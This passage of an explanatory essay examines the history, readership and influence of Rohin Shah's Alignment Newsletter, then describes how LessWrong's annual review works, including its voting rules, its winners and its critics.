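Issue 173 refers back to at least six earlier issues, including issue 87, where Shah had covered the estimate that Chinchilla overturned. These references are a modest kind of synthesis, but they only point backwards. A sent email can't change, so a subscriber who returned to issue 87 would find the old estimate with no sign that anyone had revised it. The spreadsheet was the natural place for such a correction, but Shah designed it to record his opinion of a paper when he read it, not to keep that opinion up to date.

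### Readers and hours

Shah published figures on readership after one year and again after three.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Share who opened an issue | just over 50% | about 39% |
| Opens per issue | about 450 | about 950 |
| Share who clicked a link | 10–15% | about 4% |

He did almost nothing to promote it. The announcement brought in 139 subscribers in a week. Another 112 joined, most of them through a tweet by the policy researcher Miles Brundage about his favourite newsletters. In most weeks the list grew by fewer than 25 subscribers. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry, it had more than 2,600 in May 2022.

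Opens roughly doubled between 2019 and 2021, but the number of people who clicked a link stayed at around a hundred. Shah thought this was probably because longer summaries left people less need for the original and each issue had fewer items to catch their interest. The newsletter was therefore sending no more researchers to papers than before, which doesn't matter much if its purpose was to save them from reading the papers.

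Shah guessed that all the technical and policy researchers in AI safety together would account for only 100 to 200 of the newsletter's 889 subscribers, so he drew 25 names at random and looked them up. Four belonged to the community concerned with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), and two were AI researchers sympathetic to it. Six were researchers who had shown no public interest in the subject, six were students or people interested in AI and its risks, two worked with AI startups, and he couldn't easily identify the other five. He found it very hard to say why anyone he didn't already know had subscribed. A commenter estimated from surveys of effective altruists that about a thousand people might be considering a career in the field, which would explain the total. Shah thought the number was closer to 100 or 200.

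Each issue took 15 to 20 hours in 2019, of which Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, another early contributor, did two to five. Shah spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter in its first year. He estimated that 300 to 400 of those were extra, since he would have done some of the reading anyway. The newsletter initially took him four or five extra hours a week, but this rose to eight to ten as he lost the urge to read so many papers. The extra hours were comparable to the time he had spent on two of his research projects combined, including the papers and talks.

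It is easy to work out what readers had to gain for this to pay. If an issue takes *H* hours to write and *n* people open it, the writers' time comes back when each reader saves

60*H* / *n* minutes.

With 450 opens, each reader needs to save 2 minutes to make up for 15 hours of work, or about 2.7 minutes to make up for 20. This is easy to achieve, since a reader who rightly decides not to open one paper saves enough time to cover weeks of the newsletter.

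But the sum leaves out the time readers spend on the newsletter. If an issue takes twenty minutes to read, it has to replace more than twenty-two minutes of other work, and a student who would never have looked for those papers saves no time. The open count also overstates readership, since the mail service includes people who close the message at once. And an hour of Shah's research may be worth more to the field than an hour of a curious subscriber's evening. If only working researchers count, 100 to 200 of them subscribed, and half opened each issue, then each of those readers had to save between 9 and 24 minutes a week on top of the reading time. They may have saved that much, but it is no longer obvious that they did.

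The estimate also leaves out some of the newsletter's benefits. The figure of 450 excludes people who read it on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong or Twitter, or who looked something up in the spreadsheet a year later. Shah's main aim was to help researchers learn about parts of the field outside their own specialism, rather than to save them time, and someone who finds a useful idea there may spend more time reading.

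### Silence

Apart from one colleague at CHAI with whom he often talked, Shah received a comment on the newsletter's content only about once every three or four weeks. *Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2018), his index of the issues on LessWrong, also shows little discussion. Of the first 52 issues, 34 have no comments on LessWrong, as do 82 of all 173. One exception is issue 80, with 95 comments, which was about why AI risk might be solved without extra effort from people who worry about the long-term future.

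He considered several explanations. Readers may have used the newsletter as a list of links and so had nothing to say about it. They may have found his opinions reasonable, since people on the internet usually correct someone who is wrong. But if he only told them what they already believed, he was achieving little. He thought it most likely that he told people things they hadn't known but agreed with at once, and he suspected that people don't learn much that way.

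The readers who answered gave more ordinary reasons. One wrote that most subscribers read the email and would never see a comment on the forum, while forum users might not care about the particular paper. This reader also felt less urge to correct Shah because of his policy of avoiding strong criticism, and suggested a separate forum post to discuss each important paper. Shah thought this was worth trying but expected few people to take part.

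Readers were evidently fond of the newsletter, but their votes don't show which summaries they used or whether the opinions were right either. The issue with the fourth-highest karma, number 172, has no research summaries, only an apology for a long absence and a list of announcements. The 2019 retrospective scored higher than any issue.

### Believing it because the newsletter said so

The harm that worried Shah most was an *information cascade*, in which people adopt a belief because others hold it, and each new believer then looks like further evidence for it. Suppose one of his opinions favours a claim by odds of 2 : 1, and ten researchers adopt that opinion. Another researcher asks all ten and treats their answers as independent. Using the rule for odds in Arbital's guide, this researcher multiplies by two ten times and gets 1,024 : 1. The correct odds are still 2 : 1, because all ten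 answers come from a single opinion.

Shah wrote in 2019 that nearly everyone in the field was reading the newsletter, which created the conditions for an information cascade, but he was not very worried. He thought each issue contained so much that readers would forget most individual ideas, and only a big idea that he repeated often could spread this way. His best candidate was his general opposition to the picture of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that picture still seemed quite common among researchers. He also doubted that researchers would adopt a whole paradigm merely because others had, though they might give that fact too much weight. His example eases the worry about cascades but raises doubts about the newsletter's influence, since the idea he pushed hardest had not visibly changed many minds.

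A commenter thought the format gave some protection, because readers could see that the opinion came from Shah and not from the paper's authors. The same commenter suggested having two contributors write different opinions on the same paper, to show readers that they had to judge it for themselves. Another reader, on the EA Forum, called the newsletter a prominent clearinghouse and perhaps the main source of alignment research for many subscribers. Shah agreed that its coverage greatly increased the attention work received from AI safety researchers.

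As a precaution, Shah kept strong criticism out of the public newsletter. He predicted that if he disliked a paper and then talked to its authors, his opinion of it would improve about nine times out of ten. He also wanted to leave room for views he didn't share and to avoid alienating people. The spreadsheet therefore generated a private version for CHAI with his harsher remarks and a public version without them.

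Shah's prediction could have two explanations. Authors know more about why their approach might work than they put in the paper, so talking to them corrects a reader's mistakes. But authors are also persuasive in person, and people go easier on work by someone they have just met. If Shah expected to learn that he had been too harsh, he could have raised his opinion in advance, unless the remaining tenth of conversations lowered it a great deal. Because he left the criticism out, subscribers could see what he admired but could not tell whether he thought a paper was weak or just had nothing to say about it. He conceded that this made him more likely to give a wrong impression and gave up disagreement, one of the main ways a field makes progress. He took his stronger disagreements to the forum, email and conversation, and in 2019 he and Ben Cottier drew a diagram of the field's main disputes.

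### Why he kept writing

Shah justified the newsletter mostly by its expected benefits. It might broaden what researchers knew, help newcomers who had no mentor, and show other AI researchers that people worried about long-term risk could discuss current systems sensibly. It also built his reputation and CHAI's. He was fairly confident of the gains in reputation, but wrote that those alone would not have justified his time, so his case depended on the benefits to researchers. Enough of them thanked him that he concluded it must be helping them, though he could not say how. He saw a real chance that understanding the benefits better would reverse his judgment that the newsletter was worth his time.

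Some readers described specific uses for the newsletter. One wrote that they didn't know how they would find all the relevant new papers without it. A second-year college student was building up knowledge by looking up whatever they didn't understand in the summaries. Several others were laypeople who wanted a general sense of the field. These readers cared enough to reply, so they may not be typical, and the same is true of those who praised Arbital's Bayes guide.

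Shah also gave a reason for including opinions. Researchers write papers partly to impress, and they naturally think their own ideas important, so a paper tends to overstate its case even when its authors are honest. A judgement from someone who didn't do the work helps correct for this. This is a sound argument for review, and the newsletter provided a little review, from one person in the first days after publication. One commenter wanted to know whether Shah still rated the same papers highly a year later. Shah liked the idea and thought he might write a longer summary every 25 issues. Judging by the titles, issue 84, on alignment work from 2018 and 2019, came closest to such a summary.

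### From overview to one person's selection

By the end of the first year, Shah expected to fall behind. The Alignment Forum had opened, there was more to read, and Arxiv Sanity, the tool he used to find academic papers, had almost stopped working for him. He could decide in about five minutes whether something belonged in the newsletter, but reading and summarising it took much longer.

Shah considered paying summarisers, letting anyone submit summaries while he wrote the opinions, and writing a guide for new contributors. Each would take effort to coordinate and check for quality, and he preferred to cover a smaller share of the field. On the EA Forum, one reader suggested that editing the newsletter could become a full-time job, funded by a grant or subscriptions. Shah replied that working full time would roughly double its length, and that people already didn't read all of it. Another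 reader wanted an open, exhaustive database of safety research. Shah agreed that it would be valuable and was 95% confident that nobody was building one, but thought that a full-time researcher like him should do more research instead. He promised to keep adding links but warned that the summaries would not keep up.

In the summer of 2019 Shah could manage only one issue every two weeks, so in August he asked for contributors and took on six. A month later, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced eight active summarisers, a formal application process and the option of pay for everyone who helped. Georg Arndt took over the publishing. Weekly issues resumed, and Shah found the newcomers easier to train than he had expected.

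By April 2021, more than half of the nine nominal contributors had stopped writing summaries, and the rest wrote them only occasionally. Shah still counted the scheme a success, because most of the recruits had written a fair number of good summaries before they drifted away. He chose not to keep it going by looking for new people from time to time, and he remained the maintainer. Arbital's team, by contrast, had struggled to get pages written at all. The small size of the task, the option of being paid and an editor waiting for the text probably helped the newsletter get contributions.

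He needed them less because the newsletter had changed. In 2019 he had worried that there was too much to summarise, but by 2021 he was summarising fewer items at greater length. Sometimes he gave a whole issue to one subject, such as Cartesian frames, a mathematical way to divide the world into an agent and its environment. He had also become more opinionated about what alignment researchers should know, and chose articles partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment. He thought this was because his views had settled soon after the first retrospective, when he had been in the field for about a year and a half. Before then they had seemed to change every couple of months.

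Shah wrote that the newsletter was no longer as good a source for an overview of the field, and that other researchers would probably pick quite a different set of papers. He asked readers not to treat it as an evaluation of people's work, even if they trusted him completely. He chose papers for what other researchers could learn from them, and steady progress on a known problem can matter a great deal without teaching them anything new. He also thought he often misjudged a paper's importance by his own standards.

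The change made a cascade more likely. Shah had argued that only big ideas repeated in many issues could spread too far, and he was now choosing papers partly because they agreed with his big ideas. Introducing Shah in a later interview, Wiblin said that most people working on AI safety think that, without a massive effort, AI systems will probably end up with catastrophically different goals from ours, and that Shah disagrees. A subscriber who took the newsletter for a neutral digest would have got a more optimistic picture than most people in the field had, though Shah had warned subscribers.

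He had also joined DeepMind after his PhD, and all five research papers in issue 173 came from there. The papers were important, and the issue's title, *Recent language model results from DeepMind*, made their source clear. But in 2019 a reader had suggested an independent organisation for the newsletter, partly so that nobody would have to worry about getting the spin of DeepMind or any other lab.

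### The last two issues

Issue 171 covered a debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky about how hard alignment is. The transcript of Shah and Yudkowsky's discussion of the debate begins with Shah's summary and comments, and Shah then revised the summary for the newsletter. Yudkowsky could therefore object before the summary reached subscribers, which the weekly schedule rarely allowed authors to do.

Issue 172 came out months later, on 5 July 2022, and Shah opened it by apologising for the long hiatus. He said he had been very busy and had lacked motivation, adding, "Realistically, I was also a bit tired of writing it". He intended to resume the newsletter but could not commit to publishing weekly. The rolling three-month promise of 2019 was meant for this situation, but by then it was no longer in force in practice. Issue 173 appeared on LessWrong on 20 July 2022, and the podcast version the next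 day.

No further issue has come out, and there seems to have been no announcement that the newsletter was over. In his EA Forum profile, Shah still writes that he summarises recent work in it, and he describes himself as a research scientist at DeepMind. Wiblin introduces him as DeepMind's head of AGI Safety and Alignment. His two stated reasons, lack of time and lack of motivation, fit a pattern visible from the first year, when he began doing reading for the newsletter that he would not have done otherwise. The contributors could not have taken over, because by 2022 the newsletter depended mainly on his judgement.

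### Who used it

The best evidence about readers comes from a survey that Daniel Filan, who makes a podcast about alignment research, ran in June and July 2022. He asked people how useful they found various resources for learning about the field, then multiplied each resource's average rating by the number of respondents who had used it. Across all respondents, the newsletter came fifth on this measure with 117 points, behind the 80,000 Hours podcast (167), Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (166), talks by alignment researchers (134) and Miles's videos (131).

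One commenter worked out from these scores how many respondents had used the newsletter. Among those with paid jobs in technical alignment research it was at most 6 out of 30, and among everyone who spent time on alignment problems it was 16 out of 51. The commenter felt this was low, because the main argument for the newsletter was that it kept such people up to date. Issue 172 had carried an advertisement for what looks like the same survey, which should if anything have raised the count. But no issues had come out for most of that year, and some respondents may have entered the field during the gap.

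The result is hard to reconcile with Shah's belief in 2019 that nearly everyone in the field was reading the newsletter. Perhaps they were, and the field then grew faster than the readership. A newsletter that reaches a fifth of the professionals can't easily start a cascade among them, but it also can't do much to keep the other four-fifths informed.

Reuse of the newsletter's text is easy to find but small in scale. A post on the blog New Savanna (2022) about the effects of making models larger includes part of the Gopher summary from issue 173. Because Shah cross-posted issues to the Alignment Forum, datasets built from the forum's posts also include his summaries.

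The list below Shah's retrospective shows only seven posts that link to it. Five are his own, and the other two are copies of an October 2022 announcement of a new newsletter on alignment research, posted three months after the last issue of the Alignment Newsletter. Shah had written an appendix on what he did right and wrong for anyone who might want to start a newsletter.

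## How the LessWrong annual review works

The LessWrong annual review is a two-month event each winter in which users nominate, discuss and vote on posts that are roughly one to two years old. Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, opened the first review on 21 November 2019, and it ran until January 2020. Each review is named after the year its posts were published, so the first was called the 2018 Review.

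LessWrong's wiki describes the annual review as "kind of like our site's peer review process", but the resemblance is loose. Any LessWrong user can review a post, thousands of people may already have read it, and the author can ignore the result. At a journal, an editor picks referees for their expertise, they read the paper before it is published, and the author has to answer them.

The team suggests that reviewers consider whether the post still affects their thinking or actions a year later, whether later work or criticism has invalidated it, and what follow-up they would still like to see. In an earlier version of the page, LessWrong's editors asked of each idea, "Did it continue to matter or was it just a fad?" The team hopes reviewers' answers will show which ideas are solid enough to build on, direct future readers to the best of each year's posts, and reward authors whose work has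 lasted.

### From nominations to three phases

In the first review, users nominated posts in one type of comment and assessed them in another. The team hid authors' names and put the posts in random order, but later moved away from both precautions. Raemon reasoned that voters find out who wrote a post as soon as they open it, and that they now need help with sorting more than they need a perfectly fair display.

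The 2018 Review covered about 1,500 posts, but users published about 4,250 in 2021. Spending one minute on each 2021 post would take about 70 hours. To make sorting the posts manageable, the team replaced simple nominations with a preliminary vote, and the review now has three phases.

Preliminary voting lasts two weeks. Users vote for posts that they think made an important contribution, and the strength of the vote indicates how important. One positive vote puts a post on a dashboard where others can vote on it, and two send it to the next phase. To help users remember posts, the nominations page lists those they voted on, commented on or read. Users can also submit writing from other sites, with a short review explaining why it is relevant. Raemon added this option for the 2023 Review because much research on AI safety appears elsewhere, and he wanted the forum to take account of all of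 it. According to *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023), 291 of the posts from 2021, or about one in fifteen, got through this phase, as did 339 from 2022.

The discussion phase lasts four weeks. Anyone can write a review, including people who can't vote. Raemon asks reviewers for information that other voters don't have. For example, a reviewer might report that they sent the post to about seven people and it helped them understand a particular idea, or describe how the post changed their own plans. He thinks calling a post great or overrated doesn't help much. Reports of how people used a post are evidence of its influence, but the procedure doesn't include checking them. A post with at least one written review should go on to the final vote.

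Final voting lasts another two weeks, and voters have to at least skim a post's reviews before they finalize their vote on it. The team publishes one set of results from all voters and another from those with at least 1,000 karma. It treats the results as a strong indication of what to include in its "best of" collection for that year, but reserves the right to make editorial judgements.

The rules for voters are stricter than those for reviewers. In the 2023 Review, voters had to have created their accounts before 1 January 2023, so an author could not recruit new users to vote for a post from that year. In earlier reviews, the votes of users with 1,000 karma counted three times as much as other people's. Raemon thought this cutoff was arbitrary and gave people with 1,000 karma too much power and people who had shown good judgement for much longer too little. For the 2023 Review, he planned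 to make a vote's weight rise roughly with the logarithm of the voter's karma, as it does for strong votes on ordinary posts.

### The price of a vote

Pace (2019) proposed the voting rule in *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review*. Everyone above a karma threshold, probably the 500 or so users with at least 1,000, would get a budget to divide among the nominated posts, and each further vote for the same post would use more of it than the one before. Raemon planned to make this easier by letting people first grade each post on a scale from −1 to 3, with labels such as "No", "Decent" and "Crucial". The software would then convert the grades into votes that people could adjust.

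Each voter now has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 costs 1 point, a vote of strength 4 costs 10, and a vote of strength 9 costs 45. These prices fit a simple rule, in which the first unit of strength costs 1 point, the second costs 2, the third costs 3, and so on. A vote of strength *n* then costs

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

points, which gives 1, 10 and 45. A parabola can pass through any three points, so the fit alone would mean little. But this one also gives a price of zero for not voting, and every step in it is a whole number.

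Electowiki's *Quadratic voting* gives the textbook rule, in which a vote takes points equal to the square of its weight, so a vote of 4 would take 16 points and a vote of 9 would take 81. On LessWrong, a vote of weight *n* takes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points, so a vote of 9 takes 45, a little over half as many. This formula is still quadratic, because it equals *n*²/2 + *n*/2, although a commenter on the 2023 Review called it "not a quadratic function".

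Both versions rest on the same argument. If a voter thinks each extra unit of strength on a post is worth *v*, and raising the vote from *n* − 1 to *n* takes *n* points, the value per point is *v*/*n*. The voter does best by adding to the post where this ratio is highest, and ends up with roughly the same ratio everywhere. They therefore give a post they value twice as much as another about twice the strength. If every unit took the same number of points, they would put all 500 points into their favourite. If the points needed for each further unit rose with the square of *n*, they would understate their preferences, and a post they valued four times as much would get only twice the strength. Lalley and Weyl (*Quadratic Voting*, 2018) show that only a quadratic cost makes the price of the next vote rise in proportion to the votes already bought. They conclude that this gives the best outcome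 for the voters as a whole, provided that how much people value a vote is proportional to how much they value changing the outcome.

LessWrong voters judge how important a post was, rather than voting on a result they have a personal stake in, so the conclusion applies only loosely. They also can't save leftover points for next year, which gives them a reason to use every point even if they don't have enough opinions to use them on.

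| Strength of each vote | Price | Votes that 500 points buy | Total strength | Total strength if prices were squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 124 |
| 9 | 45 | 11 | 99 | 54 |

Someone who gives eleven posts a 9 has a total strength of 99, with 5 points left over. Someone who gives fifty posts a 4 has a total strength of 200 for almost the same number of points. The rule therefore favors people who have read widely and are willing to support many posts moderately. But a higher total doesn't necessarily mean more influence on the ranking. The first voter moves each of eleven posts up by 9, which may be enough to get one of them into the top fifty. The second voter moves fifty posts up by 4, which doesn't change their order relative to each other.

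### Who can spend 500 points

A commenter on the 2024 Review thought 500 points was far too many, because most people could not use them all if they voted normally. Only very active users could, so they would have more say. The commenter expected to have to raise some votes from 1 to 4, and others from 4 to 9, just to use up the budget.

The team asks users to vote on at least six posts in the final vote, and six votes of 9 cost only 270 points. Suppose a more diligent user has read thirty of the posts and gives five of them a 9, ten a 4 and fifteen a 1. Those votes cost 340 points and have a total strength of 100. The user could spend most of the remaining points by raising four of the 4s to 9s, which would bring the cost to 480 points and the total strength to 120. But those four posts would then have top marks that the user doesn't think they deserve. An honest ballot therefore counts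 for less than an inflated one from somebody with the same opinions.

Karma widens the gap. Under the old threefold weighting, a user with 1,000 karma who gave fifty posts a 4 added 600 to the count, while a user with less karma who had read ten posts and gave each a 4 added 40. People who have read more may well deserve more influence over which posts are judged best. A smaller budget would narrow the gap, but only by scaling down the votes of the people who know the most posts, since the software shrinks any ballot that goes over the limit. The incentive to inflate votes is a stronger objection than the inequality. The team could remove that incentive without changing anyone's honest vote by telling people clearly that they needn't spend all their points.

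Users can also vote strategically as a group. When the team was choosing the voting rule for the 2018 Review, one commenter doubted that the Review needed a complicated system to prevent this, because people tend to vote strategically only when there are factions. The team could also have made votes count for less when they matched other people's, but then voters would have had trouble knowing how much their votes counted.

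Since then, posts about AI have come to dominate the forum, and a commenter on a later review worked out how a faction could favour one subject over another. Each voter's best use of 500 points would be to give +1 to 250 posts on the preferred subject and −1 to 250 on the other, which widens the gap between a post in one group and a post in the other by 2. Only about 300 posts got through the preliminary phase, so one voter could do this for all of them and have points left over. The commenter did not claim that anyone was doing this. Their main worry was that AI posts would fill the top places because most readers now come for AI, and that authors would stop writing about anything else. Much of the AI writing is also so technical that the commenter often couldn't cast an informed vote on it.

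The commenter proposed ranking AI posts and other posts separately, which would remove the reason to vote one subject down. The team replied that it would probably present the two groups separately in the top fifty. If AI posts took most of the places, it might look further down the ranking for others, but probably no lower than 75th. This helps people who write non-AI posts, but voters can still gain by voting the other subject down if everyone uses a single ballot.

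### Why the team keeps running it

Raemon values the discussion at least as much as the resulting list. He thinks the vote gets people to take part by giving the discussion stakes. He is most excited by a side effect: for two months, many members argue about how ideas fit together and arrive at a bigger picture as a group. He doesn't think the team can build a system that rewards deep understanding, so it has to rely on people to develop it along the way. Developing that understanding would be synthesis, which the procedure itself leaves to the voters.

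His requests to busy members are correspondingly modest. For the 2023 Review he asked them to spend about half an hour on nominations, write two short reviews, then write three more that would tell voters something new, and vote on at least six posts. Even so, getting people to write reviews has been difficult, and in several years the team paid for them. In *2020 Review*, for example, Vaniver (2021) announced prizes of $100 each for selected reviewers during the discussion phase. Raemon thought the biggest problem with past reviews was that people had too little incentive to write careful ones, because a review got a little attention when it was new, but a reader who followed a link to the post years later might never see it.

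Since the 2023 Review, any review with at least 10 karma appears beside the post wherever the site features winning posts, including on the "Best of LessWrong" page. Readers who skim that page see the beginning of the review, so Raemon advises reviewers to put their most important point in the first sentence.

RobertM, who announced the 2024 Review on LessWrong in December 2025, called himself one of the team's more sceptical members. He said the team argues every year about whether the review is worth the time and always decides that it is. Raemon wonders each November whether a single week of voting would be enough, but says he finds the work rewarding once he starts reviewing.

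RobertM began his case for the review by asking whether the community is "full of bullshit". He argued that every serious field has a way to keep its members from admiring their own work too much. Mathematicians have proofs, and many physicists have experiments that others can easily repeat. LessWrong's subjects offer fewer such checks. People can run experiments on machine learning systems, but it isn't clear how much they can learn from the results about the underlying questions, such as whether AI will kill everyone. He therefore thought the forum needed to re-examine the posts that excited it once the excitement had worn off. If a popular idea turned out to be wrong, he also wanted people to work out whether they could have caught the mistake at the time. He was less hopeful about spreading the correction afterwards.

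### Looking for mistakes

Commenters on the announcement doubted that the procedure could do this. One proposed an "anti-review" to find posts that many people had loved but that were false or badly confused, and compared the existing review to a common mistake in the Wason selection task, a test of reasoning. In the standard version, people see four cards and must decide which to turn over to check a rule, such as that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people correctly turn over the vowel, but many also turn over the even number, which can't disprove the rule, and neglect the odd number, which can. Similarly, reviewers looking for the best posts will find good ones whether or not most of what the forum admires is sound.

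Somebody replied that taking the high-karma posts and removing those that did well in the review already gives a list of popular mistakes. But a popular post can do badly because readers found a flaw in it, moved on to other subjects, or agreed with it so completely that nobody thought to write about it. Only the first is evidence of a mistake, and the ranking doesn't distinguish it from the others. This list also misses the most harmful mistakes, the false ideas people still believe, because those people will nominate the posts and vote for them. An anti-review would have the same weakness if the same people voted in it, and the commenter who proposed it admitted that the social dynamics would be even worse.

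Another objection concerned the rule that a post needs one written review to reach the final vote. A user who thinks an unreviewed post is bad has a reason not to criticise it, because the criticism would put it on the ballot. They could wait for somebody else to praise the post and then reply, but this is awkward to arrange. The user who raised the problem suggested that critical reviews should not count towards the requirement. Reviewers could mark their reviews as critical, or a review could be treated as critical if its writer had voted against the post. Someone replied that a new review also brings the post back to the front page, where people who liked it may see it and vote for it, but they weren't sure that this needed solving.

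The rule may do little harm to the final ranking, since voters see the criticism before they vote and can vote against the post. But if the critic keeps quiet, the post drops out with no record of what was wrong with it, and later readers see only its original karma. The proposed change would fix this with fairly little effort.

Another commenter asked why some posts had reached the final vote without a review from the discussion phase, and linked to an example. If this happens often, critics have less reason to keep quiet, because their silence no longer keeps a post off the ballot. But the rule requiring a review was meant to give voters at least one considered opinion to read. Without one, they rely on what they remember from a year or two earlier, and their votes can simply repeat the post's original reception.

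Displaying critical reviews beside the winners is the best answer to all these worries, because a critic who can't change the vote can still reach people who later read the list. When a post on AI control (preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they try to) was among the leading candidates in the 2023 Review, a critical review by another user appeared with it on the "Best of LessWrong" page. Readers who find the post there immediately see that somebody disputes it, which its karma would never have shown. But a review must earn 10 karma to appear, from much the same readers who liked the post. The page also shows reviews only for winners, so a post that did badly because of a devastating review gets no such notice.

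### The review of 2025's posts

By 4 December 2026, LessWrong did not appear to have announced a review of 2025's posts or any rules for one, but it was not yet late. The first of the seven reviews so far opened on 21 November, and the other six opened between 1 December and 5 December, the date LessWrong lists for the launch in 2023. The team published each set of results between 24 January and 7 February.

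The 2024 Review reused the previous year's instructions word for word, so it's reasonable to guess that the next one will have the same three phases. If the team also keeps the rule on accounts, voters will need to have joined before 1 January 2025. The team has always reserved the right to change the process dramatically.

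## What the annual review has selected and what came of it

The LessWrong team has published results for seven annual reviews, covering posts from 2018 to 2024.

| Posts from | Nominated | In the final vote | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | 75 | 59 |
| 2019 | – | 116 | 88 |
| 2020 | 400 | 121 | 211 |
| 2021 | 452 | 149 | 238 |
| 2022 | 339 | 168 | – |
| 2023 | 662 | 209 | 408 |
| 2024 | 671 | 196 | 363 |

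The figures for nominated posts don't all count the same thing. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (Raemon, 2023) gives 452 for 2021, much higher than the 291 that RobertM gave later. The 452 probably includes posts with a single preliminary vote, which the figure of 339 for 2022 leaves out.

The early growth in voters is also smaller than it looks, because it came mostly from letting more users vote. In the first review only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote, and 59 of the 430 eligible did. The next year other users could vote too, and Habryka wrote in *2019 Review* (2021) that participation had grown by 30% to 80%, depending on the measure. But only 61 of that year's 88 voters had at least 1,000 karma, two more than the year before.

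In the 2023 and 2024 reviews, more than 60% of voters rated five or fewer of the roughly two hundred posts on the list, although the team asks for at least six votes. Raemon reported in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025) that 161 of 408 voters cast at least six, and RobertM reported in *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026) that 135 of 363 did.

### The winners

Pace's *2018 Review* lists *Embedded Agents* first for 2018, with 209 points. The post, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. It opens a series that one newcomer later found a confusing introduction to the field. Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* had 183 points, and Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* came fourth with 98. The next year, Christiano's *What failure looks like* came first, ahead of *Risks from Learned Optimization*,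 which warns that training can produce a system with goals of its own.

In the 2020 review, the top choice depended on who voted. The clear winner among all voters was microCOVID, a tool for estimating the risk of catching Covid from everyday activities. Users with 1,000 karma preferred Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines, which forecasts when very capable AI will arrive, and Alignment Forum members preferred it by a wide margin. In *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022), Raemon tried counting the high-karma votes three times, and microCOVID still won. He suggested extra prize money for both.

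The top post from 2021, *Strong Evidence is Common*, is about reasoning in general. The highest alignment post ranked fourth and was a report from Christiano's Alignment Research Center on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. *AI Control* won for 2023. For 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith took first place and had six posts in the top fifty.

Posts about AI have taken a growing share of the top fifty. Judging by titles, 14 of the 50 winners for 2021 are plainly about AI, or 19 counting borderline cases such as a post on simulating a worm's brain. For 2023, the counts are 25 and 28. But the number in the top ten has hardly changed, with four for 2018, three for 2019, and four each for 2021 and 2023. Perhaps this is because nearly every voter can judge a post on clear thinking, while a smaller group gives strong votes to technical posts on alignment. So far, the worry that AI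 would crowd out everything else applies more to the lower places than to the top ten.

### Does the vote add anything to karma?

Habryka judges whether the review is worth the effort by whether its ranking differs from the karma ranking. After the second review, he reported little correlation between the two in either year and called this an important sanity check.

Commenters on *2018 Review* calculated a correlation of 0.355 between a post's karma and its score in the vote. It rose to 0.425 without *Affordance Widths*, which voters had pushed far down because of who wrote it. Karma therefore accounts for 13% to 18% of the variation in scores. The correlation between karma and a post's rank was 0.46. These moderate correlations probably understate the relation because they cover only the 75 posts in the vote. Most of the other 1,400 or so posts from 2018 presumably had little karma and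 would have done badly in the vote too.

A more basic weakness of the test is that a random ranking would pass it perfectly, because it would have no correlation with karma. A difference between the two lists is useful only if it comes from better judgement, and some of it is certainly noise. Half the posts in the first vote had 17 votes or fewer. Pace estimated that a change of 10 to 15 points, which two or three people could cause with moderate votes, would move a post about ten places. For the first half of the voting period, the page also listed posts in order of nominations instead of at random, and the first fifteen or so got 15% to 30% more voters. Pace trusted a post's position to within about ten places and thought the very top of the ranking was reliable.

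One voter with a strong opinion could affect a post's score as much as several moderate voters. Under the voting rules, a vote of −30 used 465 of a voter's 500 points, and someone cast one against *Realism about Rationality*. A commenter suspected that the software had inflated an ordinary "No", but the team replied that it converted a "No" to −6 at most, so the voter must have chosen −30 deliberately.

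There is some evidence that karma was less reliable than review votes for high-karma posts. Karma and review votes rose together up to about 150 karma, but a commenter saw no clear relation beyond that. The commenter took this as weak evidence of information cascades, in which karma attracts more karma. Another explanation is that until June 2018 users had to cast every karma vote at their maximum strength, which may have exaggerated the scores of the most popular posts.

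For 2024, LessWrong's ranking by karma differs from the review's. The top three posts by karma are the team's own fundraising appeal, an album of songs and an archive of OpenAI's emails, and none of the top five is by Carlsmith, who won the review. A fundraising appeal can deserve its 612 points even if nobody needs to read it two years later, so a delayed vote is a sensible way to separate such posts from the rest.

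### A post that fell

*Thoughts on Human Models* argues that it may be safer to build advanced AI systems that don't model people. It ranked so low in the 2019 review that a commenter who worked with one of its authors was dismayed, since they considered it one of the five or so most important posts for AI safety researchers in five years. The commenter had not reviewed it because they were short of time and thought it uncouth to say that a post deserved votes without giving detailed reasons, so voters never saw anyone make the case for it.

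One author blamed the post itself. When they presented the problem at conferences, people asked what to do instead, and they had no answer. Below the results, a sceptic accepted one of the post's six reasons, the one about manipulation, and found the other five weak or minor.

The author replied that the post had probably failed to convey the real reason, which is that safe reasoning about humans is hard to separate from dangerous reasoning about them. It may be easier to define the limits of reasoning about, say, better transistors, and to notice when a system exceeds them. The sceptic answered that the task matters more than whether a person is involved in training. A system trained to improve transistors would learn mainly about transistors even if a human gave the feedback, whereas one trained for marketing would learn about people. They then discussed whether iterated amplification gives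 a system a reason to manipulate its human teachers, and agreed to take part in a moderated discussion.

The discussion phase is meant for arguments like this, but this one started only after voting had ended. It produced a better statement of the post's main idea, which appears in a comment under the voting results, where readers of the post are unlikely to look.

### Reviews that corrected something

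The most thorough attempt to review alignment posts began outside the annual review. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* (2021), Shimi, Collman and Perret set out to learn what peer review for alignment would look like by reviewing posts themselves. They wanted to know how much useful feedback people would produce if they treated reviewing as part of their job, and whether researchers in such a scattered field could comment usefully on each other's work.

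Shimi and his co-reviewers chose Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so the post asks what AI developers could do with a trillion times as much computing power. Kokotajlo answers that they would very likely have transformative AI quickly. In *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"* (2021), the reviewers objected that such an increase would require many hardware breakthroughs, although Kokotajlo claimed to need no new technology.

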